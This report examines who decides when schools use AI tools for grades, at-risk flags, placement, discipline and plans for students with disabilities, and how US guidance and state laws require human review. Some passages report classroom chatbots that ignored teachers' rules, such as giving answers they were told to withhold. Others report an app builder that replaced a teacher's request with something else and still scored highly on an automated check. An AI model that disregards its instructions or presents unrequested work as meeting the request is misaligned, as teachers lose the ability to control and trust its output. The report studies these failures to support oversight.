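# Who decides when schools use AI: teachers, students and decisions about individual students, including students with disabilities

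## Decisions about a student that AI tools make or shape

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in many of the decisions they make about individual students. Software picks a student's next maths problem, proposes a grade for an essay, identifies students who may drop out so that a counsellor can be alerted, or drafts the support plan for a child with a disability. In each case somebody holds decision authority, the power to make a decision about a student or to change or refuse one that a tool proposes. It was usually easy to name that person or body with older software, but it is harder now because a company's default settings, a district's contract and a teacher using the tool may all shape a decision before it reaches the student.

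The two most important kinds of tool are adaptive tutors and generative AI. Adaptive tutors estimate what a student knows and use that estimate to choose tasks, hints or feedback. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text on request. Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, judge that tutoring systems are still the main form of AI in school teaching, while teachers use generative AI mainly to plan lessons and write tests. Students also use chatbots on their own, mostly for homework.

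### How many teachers and students use AI

The highest figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. Its survey report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that 85% of teachers had used AI for their classes in the 2024–25 school year. Among students, 86% had used it for some purpose, but only 50% had used it for school. The nationally representative samples were 806 public school teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents of students in those grades, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, according to *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*.

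Other surveys of teachers give lower numbers. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of 590 teachers used AI between August and October 2026, about the same as the 61% a year earlier but well above the 34% in 2023. Gallup's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports 59% of educators. Wording probably explains much of the gap with CDT's 85%, since CDT counted any teacher who ticked at least one item on a list of uses. CDT also left out elementary schools. Surveys also differ on whether use is still growing. Education Week cites one by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in which the use of AI for teaching maths rose from 45% in 2025 to 74% in 2026.

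RAND's newest figures on students cover only homework. In its survey of about 1,800 teenagers aged 12 to 18, the share using AI for homework rose from 40% in May 2025 to 49% in May 2026, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* (2026). RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports 57% for teenagers in families earning $150,000 or more and 43% for those in families earning below $50,000. A year earlier, both groups were at about 39%. When Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people's use of technology, asked 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026 about schoolwork more broadly, 70% said they used AI for it, according to Langreo and Baker's *How Teens Are Using AI* (2026).

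None of these totals shows how often AI is used in decisions about individual students, because they also count teachers who only ask a chatbot for a lesson plan. CDT's list of classroom uses comes closer, since it includes grading tools, adaptive testing, targeted support for students and remote proctoring (software that watches a student during a test). At least 30% of teachers reported each of the nine uses on the list, so at least that share use AI in grading or testing.

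### The decisions, from the next exercise to the plan of support

The stakes depend mostly on how long a mistake lasts and how hard it is to undo, so they are lowest when a tool chooses **the next exercise or hint**. An adaptive tutor for fractions, for example, records each answer, updates its estimate of whether the student has mastered each skill, and gives more problems on the weak ones until the estimate passes a threshold. If the estimate is wrong, the student loses a few minutes, and the next answers tend to correct it. But the tutor makes this choice over and over, and a steady lean towards easy work could set a student back considerably over a term without any single exercise looking like an error.

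Some systems let students choose what to practise, and a teacher may step in with work she has chosen herself, as Nagashima and colleagues describe. They compare the student's control with the system's in four areas, using a scheme from earlier work by Vincoli and colleagues. The first is this choice of content, and the second is help, where either the student asks for a hint or the system offers one unprompted. The other two are data, meaning what the student shares with the system, and collaboration, meaning whether and with whom the student works. A student might choose freely in one area but have no control over the others.

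A teacher can give a chatbot an essay and a marking scheme and get back **feedback, a grade or both**. The student can ignore a bad comment, but a bad grade goes on the record and counts towards the final mark. A student who never learns how the teacher arrived at the grade has little basis for an appeal.

**An at-risk flag** comes from an early-warning system, software that predicts which students are likely to fail or leave school. Such a system typically combines attendance, grades and disciplinary records into a risk score for each student and shows a counsellor or principal the students with the highest scores. The flag's effect on a student depends almost wholly on how adults respond. They may arrange a tutor and call home, or a teacher may come to expect less of the student. A student who needs help but isn't flagged may go without it.

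**Course placement** can affect a student for years. A school might use software to predict students' chances of passing algebra from their past test scores, and enrol those above a cut-off. Because mathematics courses build on one another, a student who misses algebra one year may be unable to take advanced courses several years later.

For **discipline**, a common tool is the AI content detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text. A teacher who suspects cheating may run an essay through one and treat the result as evidence. Teachers in CDT's survey reported students who lost credit, received detention or a suspension, or failed a class over AI cheating. They also reported accusations that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong. A suspension may last two days while a placement lasts for years, but the student may have to live with the accusation after the suspension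 ends.

AI tools that shape placement or discipline, unlike those that choose exercises, affect decisions in which schools already treat groups of students unequally. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) notes that students of colour in the United States have less access to honours and Advanced Placement courses and are more likely to face discipline that removes them from the classroom.

**Support for a student with a disability** is the most heavily regulated of the six decisions. In the United States, it is usually recorded in one of two documents. One is the individualized education program (IEP), the written plan of goals, services and placement that US law requires for a student in special education. The IEP team, which includes the parents and, where appropriate, the student, writes and revises it.

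A Section 504 plan lists accommodations and services for a student with a disability, even if the student doesn't need special education. It is named after a section of the Rehabilitation Act, a federal law against disability discrimination. An accommodation is a change in how a school teaches or tests a student that removes a barrier caused by the disability, such as extra time for a student who reads slowly.

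The AI tool used to write plans for students with disabilities is often a general chatbot, which turns a teacher's notes into draft goals or suggests accommodations. In CDT's survey, 57% of the 275 licensed special education teachers said they used AI for these plans in some way. An error in the draft can do lasting harm if it stays in the final plan. If the plan omits a service, the student may not get it for months.

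### Four degrees of delegation

A tool's role in any of these decisions can range from informing a person, to recommending a decision, to acting unless somebody overrides it (replaces or cancels its output), to acting alone.

| Degree | What the tool does | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Points out claims without evidence and gives no grade | Reads the essay and sets the grade |
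| Recommends | Proposes a B, with reasons | Accepts or changes the B before it counts |
| Acts unless overridden | Enters a B in the gradebook | May change it; the B stands if she does nothing |
| Acts alone | Enters a B that the teacher cannot change | Has no part in the decision |

People often call the safer arrangements "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or makes the decision before the system's output takes effect. In the table, the teacher is in the loop when a tool only informs or recommends, but nobody is when a tool acts alone.

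The case in between causes most of the confusion. There is a human in the loop if the gradebook holds the B back until the teacher has looked at it, but not if the student gets the B at once and the teacher can correct it later, however easily. An adaptive tutor usually works in the second way. It would be hard to run otherwise, because a teacher with thirty students working at once cannot approve each problem before it appears, though she can watch a dashboard and step in.

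Inge Molenaar, who studies how teachers and AI can share the work of teaching, has proposed a similar scale. As Nagashima and colleagues summarise it, her framework sets out successive phases of automation, according to how far teachers could hand their tasks to AI. In the phase she calls "Partial Automation", the AI handles specific tasks while the teacher monitors it. This corresponds most closely to a tool that acts unless overridden, provided the teacher can also intervene, because a tool that the teacher can only monitor is one that acts alone.

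Molenaar's scale describes how much of a teacher's work has passed to the technology, whereas the four degrees apply to one decision at a time. During a single lesson, a tutoring system might assign exercises unless the teacher objects, recommend which students should work together, and only inform her that a student has been stuck for ten minutes. A single label for the lesson would hide these differences. Molenaar's scale also has the teacher at one end and the machine at the other, and Nagashima and colleagues point out that research in this tradition often leaves out the views of school students. Under the four degrees, the person who overrides the tool can also be a student, such as one who skips a problem the system has assigned.

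### Choosing the tool, setting it up and deciding the case

Authority over a decision can lie with the student, a parent, the teacher, the IEP team, the school or district, or the software vendor. Often several of them share it, and it helps to distinguish the power to choose the tool, to set it up and to decide the individual case.

Districts hold much of the power to choose. In September 2026 the two largest in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, held back students' use of AI tools while they considered how to proceed, according to Education Week's *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (2026). Teachers also choose when they adopt a platform such as MagicSchool, which offers AI tools for educators. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, draws on about 87,000 US educators, who are only the most active 5% of users. Sometimes vendors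 make the choice for everyone, and 24% of teachers in CDT's survey said that AI had been added automatically to a tool they already used.

At home, students and parents decide whether to use AI, often with little direction from the school. RAND's *Schools, Cell Phones, and AI* (2026) reports that only about a third of students surveyed in December 2025 said their school had schoolwide rules on AI, and many did not know. Parents' views seem to matter more. Among 533 teenagers whose parents also took part in RAND's 2026 survey, 81% of those who thought their parents encouraged AI use had used it for homework, compared with 38% of those who thought their parents discouraged it. The matched sample was small and RAND did not design it to represent the country, as EdexLive notes, and the correlation does not prove that parents' encouragement caused the use.

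Setting up an AI tool attracts less attention than buying it, but the settings determine how much of a decision is left to the tool. They include which records an early-warning system uses, what marking scheme a grading tool applies, what level of certainty a tutoring program requires before it moves a student on, and whether a proposed grade needs approval. The vendor supplies the defaults, a district administrator may adjust some of them, and the teacher may be unable to see them.

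When people say that a teacher stays in charge, most of them mean the power to decide the individual case, such as what grade to give an essay or how to respond to a flag. For an IEP, the team holds this power together. How much it matters depends on the other two powers. Suppose that an early-warning system scores every student from 0 to 100 and the district has set it to report those above 70. A counsellor can look into a warning about a student who scores 82 and dismiss it. But she gets no warning about a student who scores 65, so the person who chose 70 has in effect made that decision for her.

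## What human-centred design requires of an AI tool in a school

Human-centred design means building a system around the needs, abilities and control of the people who use it or are affected by it, and involving them in the design. In a school, it applies to choices made long before a counsellor opens her dashboard, such as reporting only students who score above 70.

### Usability and the final say

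The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the usual reference on human-centred design, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). The standard defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics, the study of how people and systems work together. ISO reviewed the text in 2025 and left it unchanged.

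By this definition, a system is usable when particular people in a particular setting can use it to reach particular goals accurately, without wasted effort and to their satisfaction. The setting includes the social and organisational environment as well as the equipment. A dashboard that is clear to a researcher viewing data on five students may be useless to a teacher who has thirty students in the room and a minute to look at it.

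ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it. A counsellor who reads students' risk scores is a user. A student may not know he has a score, but he is still a stakeholder, ISO's term for anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system.

Designers who follow the standard start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments. They involve users throughout, test the design from the users' point of view, and repeat these steps as needed. They consider the whole experience of using the system and work in teams that include people from several disciplines.

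A grading tool that enters a fair grade in seconds could count as highly usable even if no teacher could change the grade, so usability alone doesn't determine who has the final say. Much depends on the goal the designers write down. The tool succeeds if the goal is to mark thirty essays by Friday, but it fails if the goal is a grade the teacher can defend to the student and his parents, because she can't check, explain or correct it.

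### Four requirements for a school tool

If designers treat responsibility for the decision as part of the teacher's task, a school tool has to meet four requirements. The teacher must be able to inspect the reasons for its output, and both she and the student must be able to get an explanation they understand. A person must be able to override the output at the moment of use, and the people the tool affects must help design it.

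Inspection lets a professional compare the tool's reasons with what she knows. Suppose an early-warning system gives a student a score of 82 and shows that most of it comes from absences in October. The counsellor knows he was in hospital that month, so she can discount the score. If she saw only the number, she would have to trust it or ignore it. Inspection is harder with generative AI. When a teacher asks a chatbot why it proposed a B, it generates an explanation that may not describe what produced the grade. She can check the grade more reliably if the tool links each point to a line of the marking scheme and a passage in the essay.

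An explanation has to suit the person who receives it. A list of weighted factors may help the counsellor but mean nothing to a fourteen-year-old, who needs to know what the school thinks is wrong and what he can do about it. Some researchers doubt that designers can meet this requirement for complex systems. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2025 workshop where researchers from several fields debated whether to demand explainable AI or to teach people to cope with "black boxes", systems whose workings they can't see. The participants noted that full explainability is hard to achieve and that people often fail to understand even a transparent system. They favoured combining both approaches, with explanations designed for a purpose such as making an informed decision. For tutoring systems, they wanted teachers to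 understand how the AI generates its feedback and whether it draws on the teachers' own materials.

Teaching people to cope is reasonable when a tool picks a student's next exercise, since he will soon find out whether it suited him. It is much less reasonable for course placement, where a student may wait a year to discover the mistake and needs reasons he can dispute now.

Teachers need to be able to override an AI tool within the time that the decision allows. A teacher who must email the vendor to change an assignment can't realistically override the tool during a lesson. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, teachers preferred AI suggestions they could inspect and reject. But *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), a study of software for pairing students during a lesson, warns that too many options can slow a teacher down and disrupt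 the class. An AI tutor used by a whole class at once might therefore need only a few large controls, such as "pause everyone" and "give this student something else", with the finer settings on a page that the teacher opens before the lesson.

The requirement that affected people help design the tool comes from participatory design. This tradition began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions to give workers a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. The case for involving workers was partly practical, since they know things about their jobs that designers don't, and partly about power, since the systems would change those jobs. Both arguments apply to schools, although students have less bargaining power than union members.

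### Why control depends on accessibility

A student controls a setting only if they can operate it. ISO defines accessibility as the extent to which people with the widest range of needs, characteristics and capabilities can use a system to reach their goals, either directly or through assistive technology such as a screen reader, which reads the display aloud. The 2019 edition of the standard added information on accessibility.

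The US nonprofit CAST developed universal design for learning, a framework in which teachers plan for differences among students from the start instead of adapting a finished lesson for the few who can't follow it. Teachers give students more than one way to engage with the work, to take in information, and to act and show what they have learned. For example, a class might read a chapter or listen to it, then answer in writing or in a recorded talk. Good universal design makes some accommodations unnecessary, but the school must still provide any others a student needs.

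Designers of AI tools often apply the framework to content, by adding captions or read-aloud, but forget the controls. If an AI tutor's button for skipping a problem is an icon with no text label, a blind student using a screen reader can't tell what it does. A prompt that gives students ten seconds to object to a new assignment shuts out anyone who types slowly or uses a switch instead of a keyboard. A student with a reading disability may be unable to challenge a grade if the reasons are given only in dense paragraphs.

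Such faults change how much the school has delegated to the tool. For most of the class, the tutor acts unless someone overrides it, but for a blind student who can't find the skip button, it acts alone until somebody steps in. Faults can also limit teachers' oversight. If a dashboard marks struggling students in red and the rest in green, a colour-blind teacher gets less information from it than her colleagues do. Designers can find these faults only by testing the controls with people who have the relevant disabilities.

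### Content, help, data and working together

Accessible controls do not settle which decisions a student should control. In *Multidimensional student agency in learning with AI*, Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2025) objected that earlier research had treated a student's control as a single quantity that the software could grant or withhold. They proposed instead the four areas already described, using the term "co-orchestration" for collaboration. Their later study, *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (2026), illustrates each area with one case in which the student has more control and one in which the AI has more.

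| Area | The student has more control | The AI has more control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Chooses problems she has already practised | Assigns a hard problem because it estimates that she is ready |
| Help and feedback | Asks for a hint when she wants one | Gives feedback after several wrong answers in a row |
| Data | Decides not to share her learning data with her teacher | Sends the data to the teacher without telling her |
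| Co-orchestration | Picks her partner for a group task | Forms groups according to students' performance |

A designer can use the scheme as a checklist. Many products advertised as offering "student choice" let students choose only content. A student might choose every exercise in such a product while the software reports each of her errors to the teacher. The 16 secondary students in Germany whom Vincoli and colleagues interviewed cared more about controlling their data than about choosing content, so such a product would offer them the choice they wanted less.

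The areas also affect each other. If a student withholds her answers from an adaptive tutor, it will choose less suitable problems for her. Withholding them only from her teacher doesn't affect the tutor's estimate of what she knows, so a good design would let her make the two decisions separately. It would also have to tell her what she gives up, because a teacher who can't see that she is stuck won't know to help.

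The table leaves out the teacher because each case sets the student against the AI. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* cites earlier work by Eshel and Kohavi, who argued that teachers and students can both have a high degree of control at the same time. For example, a teacher might select five fractions exercises that suit the week's lesson and let each student choose two, and the AI tutor can recommend one without assigning it. This works less well when the teacher and student want incompatible things, as when a student wants to keep her errors private and the teacher wants to see them.

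The four areas cover what happens while a student learns. They barely cover decisions about a student, such as grades, at-risk flags, placements and accusations of cheating. In these decisions, the student rarely works with the tool and depends on an adult to control it.

### Four conditions for meaningful human control

Researchers who study automated vehicles and hiring software have asked what that adult would need. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes four properties that a system must have for people to have real control over it. Viberg and colleagues apply them to education as four conditions for human oversight. An early-warning system shows what each would involve.

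One condition is that people set limits on what the AI may do in morally sensitive matters, and that the system stays within them. A district might allow risk scores to trigger an offer of tutoring and a call home, but forbid their use in discipline or course placement. A written policy isn't enough if the software copies every score into the file the placement committee reads.

Staff must also understand the task in a way that is compatible with what the AI tool does. If the software accurately estimates the chance that a student will fail one course, but the counsellor reads the score as the chance that he will drop out of school, she may put great effort into the wrong problem.

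Responsibility has to match the control a person actually has. A principal can't fairly blame a counsellor for missing a student with a score of 65 if the settings hid the student from her and only the district could change those settings. This condition comes closest to meaningful oversight, meaning review by a person with the information, time, competence and power to change the result. It rules out having a teacher sign for two hundred proposed grades when she had only an hour to read them.

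Finally, a school must be able to trace what the AI does back to what people decided. When a parent asks why nobody offered his son help, the school should be able to find out who set the cut-off at 70, when and why. Without a record, people blame the software and no one has to answer for the setting.

*Meaningful human control* describes the four conditions as starting points that designers must adapt to each system. A system must meet each condition at least partly to be under meaningful control, but meeting all four does not guarantee it. The underlying theory has two tests. Tracking is whether the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and tracing is whether someone can follow an outcome back to a person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. A district that improves on any of the four conditions should do better on at least one of these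 tests.

Oversight also has drawbacks. Participants in the workshop that Viberg and colleagues describe warned that it can reduce people's freedom if it becomes excessive monitoring, and that it often requires collecting more data about students. They also thought that automation without human review could sometimes increase human control. For example, if an AI comments on first drafts unchecked, a teacher may have more time to discuss the comments with her students. So the conditions don't require a person to check every output, but a school has to decide which outputs to review because reviewers' time is limited.

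### Whether configured chatbots do what teachers intended

Vendors often respond to demands for control by giving teachers more settings. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works. In the summer of 2026, they ran workshops for 27 middle school teachers from two US states. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and try out chatbots for their students, mostly for science or computational thinking. They then discussed the chatbots in focus groups.

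The software required no programming. A teacher described in her own words what the chatbot was for in a box labelled Purpose and how it should behave in a box labelled Rules. She could also give it a character and a tone of voice, and choose which of six AI models it used. Most teachers used Rules to describe a way of teaching, such as guiding students step by step. Fourteen of the 27 also used it to set limits, such as refusing off-topic questions or not giving answers away.

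The researchers then compared the chatbots' replies to the teachers' test messages with the instructions the teachers had written. They used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the replies from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria, and counted a chatbot as passing a criterion if it scored at least 3.

| Criterion | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the message | 24 | 88.9% |
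| Keeps to the character and tone | 22 | 81.5% |
| Follows the rules | 19 | 70.4% |
| Serves the purpose | 16 | 59.3% |

The chatbots did best at sounding right and worst at the job teachers had built them for. This is a problem for oversight, because a fluent and friendly reply gives a busy teacher little reason to look closer. Some teachers noticed failures themselves. One had told her chatbot not to give the answer, and found that one model followed the instruction while another gave the answer anyway. In another group, a chatbot about the water cycle correctly declined to answer a question on a different subject.

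A score of 3 on rules meant that a reply followed most of them, so a chatbot could pass while breaking the rule the teacher cared about most. The purpose score may understate how well a chatbot does, because a purpose such as helping students plan an experiment covers a whole conversation, and Riahi and colleagues suggest that a single reply may not reflect it well. The gap between the rules and purpose results is also only three chatbots out of 27.

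The scoring method adds some uncertainty. Two researchers checked the AI's scores on 58 exchanges, refined the instructions and scored the same 58 again. People and AI then gave identical scores 82.8% of the time, but agreement might be lower on exchanges not used to refine the instructions. The larger limitation is that teachers wrote the test messages during a short workshop. Students who repeatedly press a chatbot for answers over several weeks might well find more failures.

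Riahi and colleagues explain the results with two gaps described by the design theorist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions a system offers for getting it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system does and the person's ability to judge whether it met her goal. The workshops showed signs of both. One teacher said she didn't understand what the sliders for traits such as "assertiveness" were for. Others could see that their chatbots were not responding as planned. The researchers recommend tools that would show teachers which of their instructions a chatbot is not following.

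Teachers in the focus groups wanted to follow what students did with the chatbots, but preferred alerts to reading every conversation. One warned that parents might object to a teacher watching their children at all times. An alert saves time, but it brings back the problem of who sets the cut-off for sending one.

### Why an approval button is not enough

Another common answer is to have the teacher approve the output before it takes effect. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) argues that teacher agency requires more than an approval button. A teacher must also be able to shape the goals, interpret the evidence, respond to her own class and act within her institution's rules. If she can only accept or reject the output, she has no influence over what the tool proposes.

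Their own evidence is small but shows how the difficulty arises. At a three-hour workshop in mid-2026, the team, from Singapore University of Technology and Design, offered educators a system that turns a written description into a classroom app. They traced six attempts to build an app, made from three accounts. The system expanded each description into a specification, then planned, generated and checked the app. The educator's own words made up between 2% and 7.5% of each specification.

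In one attempt the account holder asked for a companion that would discuss originality and the use of AI with students and encourage critical thinking. The system classed the request as "retrieval practice" (practice at recalling facts) and produced flashcards under a related title. An automated review did not recommend approval and flagged the app for human review, but the app then scored 95 on an automated check of its security and structure, where the required minimum was 60. A teacher who saw the familiar title, the high score and a button marked "approve" could easily have approved an app that didn't do what was requested.

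For such cases Kadir and colleagues propose four tests:

- **Attributable:** one can find out which rule, model or person changed the teacher's request.
- **Inspectable:** the teacher can compare what she asked for with what she got.
- **Validated within a stated scope:** a security score is labelled as one, so that nobody reads it as a judgement of the teaching.
- **Contestable:** she can accept, edit or reject a change in the language of teaching, without having to decode the software's internal terms.

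Four other attempts, all from one account, failed the last test. They produced no usable app, and the stored error messages contained internal categories such as "reflection journal" but no suggestions for what the educator might change.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't run the finished apps or interview the people who had asked for them, and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the system. Some of the unrequested changes also filled real gaps, such as requirements for accessibility and data storage that the educators had left out. The traces support the narrower conclusion that approval protects a teacher only if she can see what changed between her request and the result.

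### Who takes part in design

*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) is a systematic review of 108 papers on AI in education and on learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students to improve teaching. The reviewers looked only at work with a human-centred approach, where one would expect participation to be strongest. They found some attention to human control, but little involvement of end users in design. They recommended that designers involve the people who will use a system, especially students, in deciding where automation should stop.

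The review covers research papers, mostly written before generative AI spread through schools, so it can't show what commercial vendors do now. More recently, Vincoli and colleagues describe a similar pattern for younger students. They write that school students are still largely excluded from the development of classroom AI, and that developers usually treat teachers as the main users.

Involving teachers in design can change what designers build. Nagashima and colleagues note that researchers who design tools with teachers typically learn that teachers don't want to hand over all of their tasks. A company that asked only how much time its product saved would be unlikely to learn this.

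Students can also have more or less influence when they take part. The 16 students in Germany reacted to eight storyboards that the researchers had drawn, each showing either the student or the AI in full control. This is a sensible way to learn what young people think of technology they have never used, but the researchers had already chosen the options. Students would have more influence if they could propose their own options, and still more if a school had to answer their objections before buying the tool.

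For the early-warning system, that would mean asking students and families, before the district sets the cut-off, which records the software may use, what a flag should lead to and how a student can dispute one. It would also mean asking again after a term, because ISO expects designers to involve users throughout development and to monitor a system over the long term. The group consulted would have to include students with disabilities and students whom the school has flagged before, because they are the most likely to encounter the tool's mistakes and a general call for volunteers could easily miss them.

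## How guidance and law turn these requirements into duties

Governments, courts and exam boards have made some requirements of human-centred design compulsory and left others as advice. For example, a district that sets the cut-off for its early-warning system without asking any families has ignored good design practice, but it may not have broken any rule. The rules are easiest to compare by which decisions they cover, who must review the tool's output, what the reviewer must be able to do, and what happens if nobody reviews it.

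### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government's fullest treatment of the subject is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Education published after listening sessions with more than 700 people. Its main recommendation was to keep "humans in the loop". The Department wanted AI to work like an electric bike, whose rider stays aware and in control while the motor reduces the effort, rather than like a robot vacuum, which does its job without anyone's involvement or oversight.

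The Department used "in the loop" more loosely than the definition given earlier, which requires review before the output takes effect. In one arrangement it described, a teacher delegates feedback on a maths assignment to the software, monitors how it does, and takes back control when necessary. By the stricter definition, nobody is in the loop when the student receives that feedback. The looser usage allows for adaptive tutors, but it also lets a vendor claim a human in the loop for almost any tool that can be switched off.

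The Department wanted people involved in every kind of decision. It suggested that schools be "very careful" about delegating consequential ones to AI, such as placement in a next course or disciplinary referrals. Its main reason was that software often lacks context. Suppose three students make the same mistake in mathematics. One has an IEP because of a vision problem, another has misunderstood the concept, and the third has just had a frustrating time in the playground. A teacher who knows this would respond differently to each, but some adaptive products at the time looked only at a student's success on the last three problems.

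The Department called for AI that is "inspectable, explainable, overridable". A teacher reviewing the software's decisions should be able to see which students it keeps assigning remedial work, learn why, and change the assignment. These properties match three of the four design requirements above. The Department covered the fourth, participation, separately by urging that teachers help design, choose and evaluate the tools.

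The Department also asked for teachers to be protected when they overrule the software. Designers can't supply that protection. If a principal demands a written justification each time a teacher departs from a recommendation, the teacher will soon stop using the override button, however prominent it is. The Department wanted people other than teachers in the loop too, and gave the example of a guardian who disputes a course placement because the school relied on the wrong data about the child.

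According to a notice at the front of the report, its contents do not have the force of law, apart from any existing legal requirements it describes. In its short handout on the report, *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, the Department called on everyone in education to adopt humans in the loop as a key criterion, but a district that declined faced no penalty.

The Trump administration closed the Department's Office of Educational Technology, which had issued the report, in March 2025, K-12 Dive reported. The Department has also rescinded a civil-rights resource on discriminatory uses of AI. Its next major statement on AI in schools was a July 2025 letter to its grant recipients. According to the Department, the letter confirmed that they could spend federal money on AI under existing programmes if they met those programmes' legal requirements.

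Some of the permitted uses shape decisions about individual students. THE Journal's *ED Offers Guidance on the Use of Federal Grants* (2025) lists teaching tools that adapt in real time, software that matches students with tutors, and predictive models that help educators identify students who need more advice or support. A district could therefore use federal money for a system much like the early-warning system described earlier.

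The letter also set out principles that AI projects should be educator-led, ethical, accessible, transparent and compliant with data protection rules. North Dakota's summary for schools explains "educator-led" as AI that supports teachers, tutors, advisers and leaders. That explanation gives much less detail about the reviewer than the 2023 report did. A district could call its early-warning system educator-led because a committee of teachers chose it, even if no counsellor could inspect or change a score. The Department did stress that parents should take part in decisions about adopting new technology, but this gives them no say in decisions about individual students.

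In April 2026 the Department went further in promoting AI with its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026). A supplemental priority lets the Secretary of Education favour certain projects when awarding competitive grants. She can fund only applications that meet it, prefer them over others, or merely invite them. In *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey stresses that the AI priority is neither a regulation nor a mandate.

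The priority covers projects that use AI to tutor students, personalise their lessons, help those below grade level, and support special education. The Department defined AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the definition includes tools that act alone. The Department attached no conditions to these tools, and the priority does not require human review of any decision.

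More than 300 parties had commented on the draft, and some asked for such conditions. Many wanted schools to get parents' consent before using AI tools, and some wanted the Department to require notice and a right to opt out. The Department replied that states and localities were best placed to decide how to keep students safe and communicate about technology. One commenter asked that projects document the data sources, limitations and biases of AI used in high-stakes decisions such as grading and placement. The Department refused this too, saying it would duplicate existing law.

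The Department's reason for refusing to require parental consent is at least consistent with how the United States runs its schools, where states and districts make most of the decisions. Its argument that existing rules were enough is weaker. It cited its 2025 letter, civil-rights and disability law, and general grant regulations. The two grant regulations it described in detail concern copyright and federal agencies' access to records. Neither would require a school to explain to a parent why software had recommended a lower mathematics course.

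In response to comments, the Department added the word "ethical" to the part on using AI, and a provision on universal design for learning. But Bailey thinks the Department may regret sidestepping parental consent, because opposition to AI and screens in schools is growing. He also argues that the priority suits chatbots better than newer systems that work on their own for hours. Schools have a greater need for a rule about which decisions people must make when they use systems that run with fewer human checks.

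### Decisions that states and districts keep from AI

Several states are writing such rules. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, counted 71 bills in 27 states on AI in classroom teaching during the 2026 session. States had enacted 11 of them by 10 June (*Legislative Tracker*, 2026). Most of the enacted laws the tracker describes concern what students learn about AI or require districts to write a policy, but Oklahoma's also limits what AI may decide.

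The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) became law in May. The governor approved it on the 12th, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026). According to FutureEd's summary, AI may not be the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. Educators must direct the use of AI, with a human in the loop. Every district must adopt a written policy before the 2027–28 school year that lists approved and prohibited uses in teaching. Parents can opt their children out of AI tools that students use directly, without academic penalty.

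The word "primary" is hard to apply. If a tool proposes a B and the teacher reads the essay closely before agreeing, her judgement is the primary basis for the grade, but if she accepts thirty proposed grades in five minutes, the primary basis is the tool's output. The gradebook looks the same in both cases, so a district can't tell whether it is complying unless it knows how the teacher reviewed the proposed grades.

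Other legislatures have considered different wording, and small changes affect how much a tool may do. The *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would require districts to prohibit teachers from using AI to score or grade any task that requires professional judgement. Teachers could presumably still use it to grade a multiple-choice quiz. A bill on discipline in the Washington State Legislature would prohibit schools from using an automated system as the "sole or determinative basis" for a decision, and from suspending a student solely because of a system's prediction, score or classification.

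FutureEd also describes a West Virginia bill that would stop AI from making high-stakes decisions independently and a South Carolina bill that would ban automated high-stakes decisions that lack meaningful human oversight. The table compares what would happen under each of the five state texts if a person accepted the tool's proposal after a quick glance. The last column is an interpretation, because courts have not yet settled what these phrases mean.

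| State text | What AI may not do | If a person approves at a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, law | Be the primary basis for a high-stakes decision | Probably a breach, but hard to prove |
| Illinois, bill | Assign a grade where the task needs professional judgement | Arguably a breach, because the teacher used AI to assign the grade |
| Washington, bill | Be the sole or determinative basis for discipline | Probably a breach, if the output settled the matter |
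| West Virginia, bill | Make a high-stakes decision independently | Possibly allowed, because a person approved it |
| South Carolina, bill | Make a high-stakes decision without meaningful human oversight | A breach, if "meaningful" requires real scrutiny |

A ban on "independent" decisions is therefore the easiest to satisfy with an approval button. The Washington bill is harder to satisfy because its test is what actually determined the outcome. It also bars schools from relying solely on data from surveillance technology "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". This comes close to specifying the reviewer's task, since a principal would have to find out what happened rather than just reread the alert.

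New York City has gone further than any of these states, at least in its wording. Guidance published in March by the New York City Department of Education (2026) sorts uses of AI into traffic-light categories. Staff may use AI to brainstorm or format a document, but not for grading, counselling, monitoring behaviour or developing accommodations for students with disabilities.

Other uses fall between these and need significant oversight, including finding trends in student data, producing translations, and adapting materials for students with disabilities. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*, a trained professional must review the output before anyone uses it with students. This review puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

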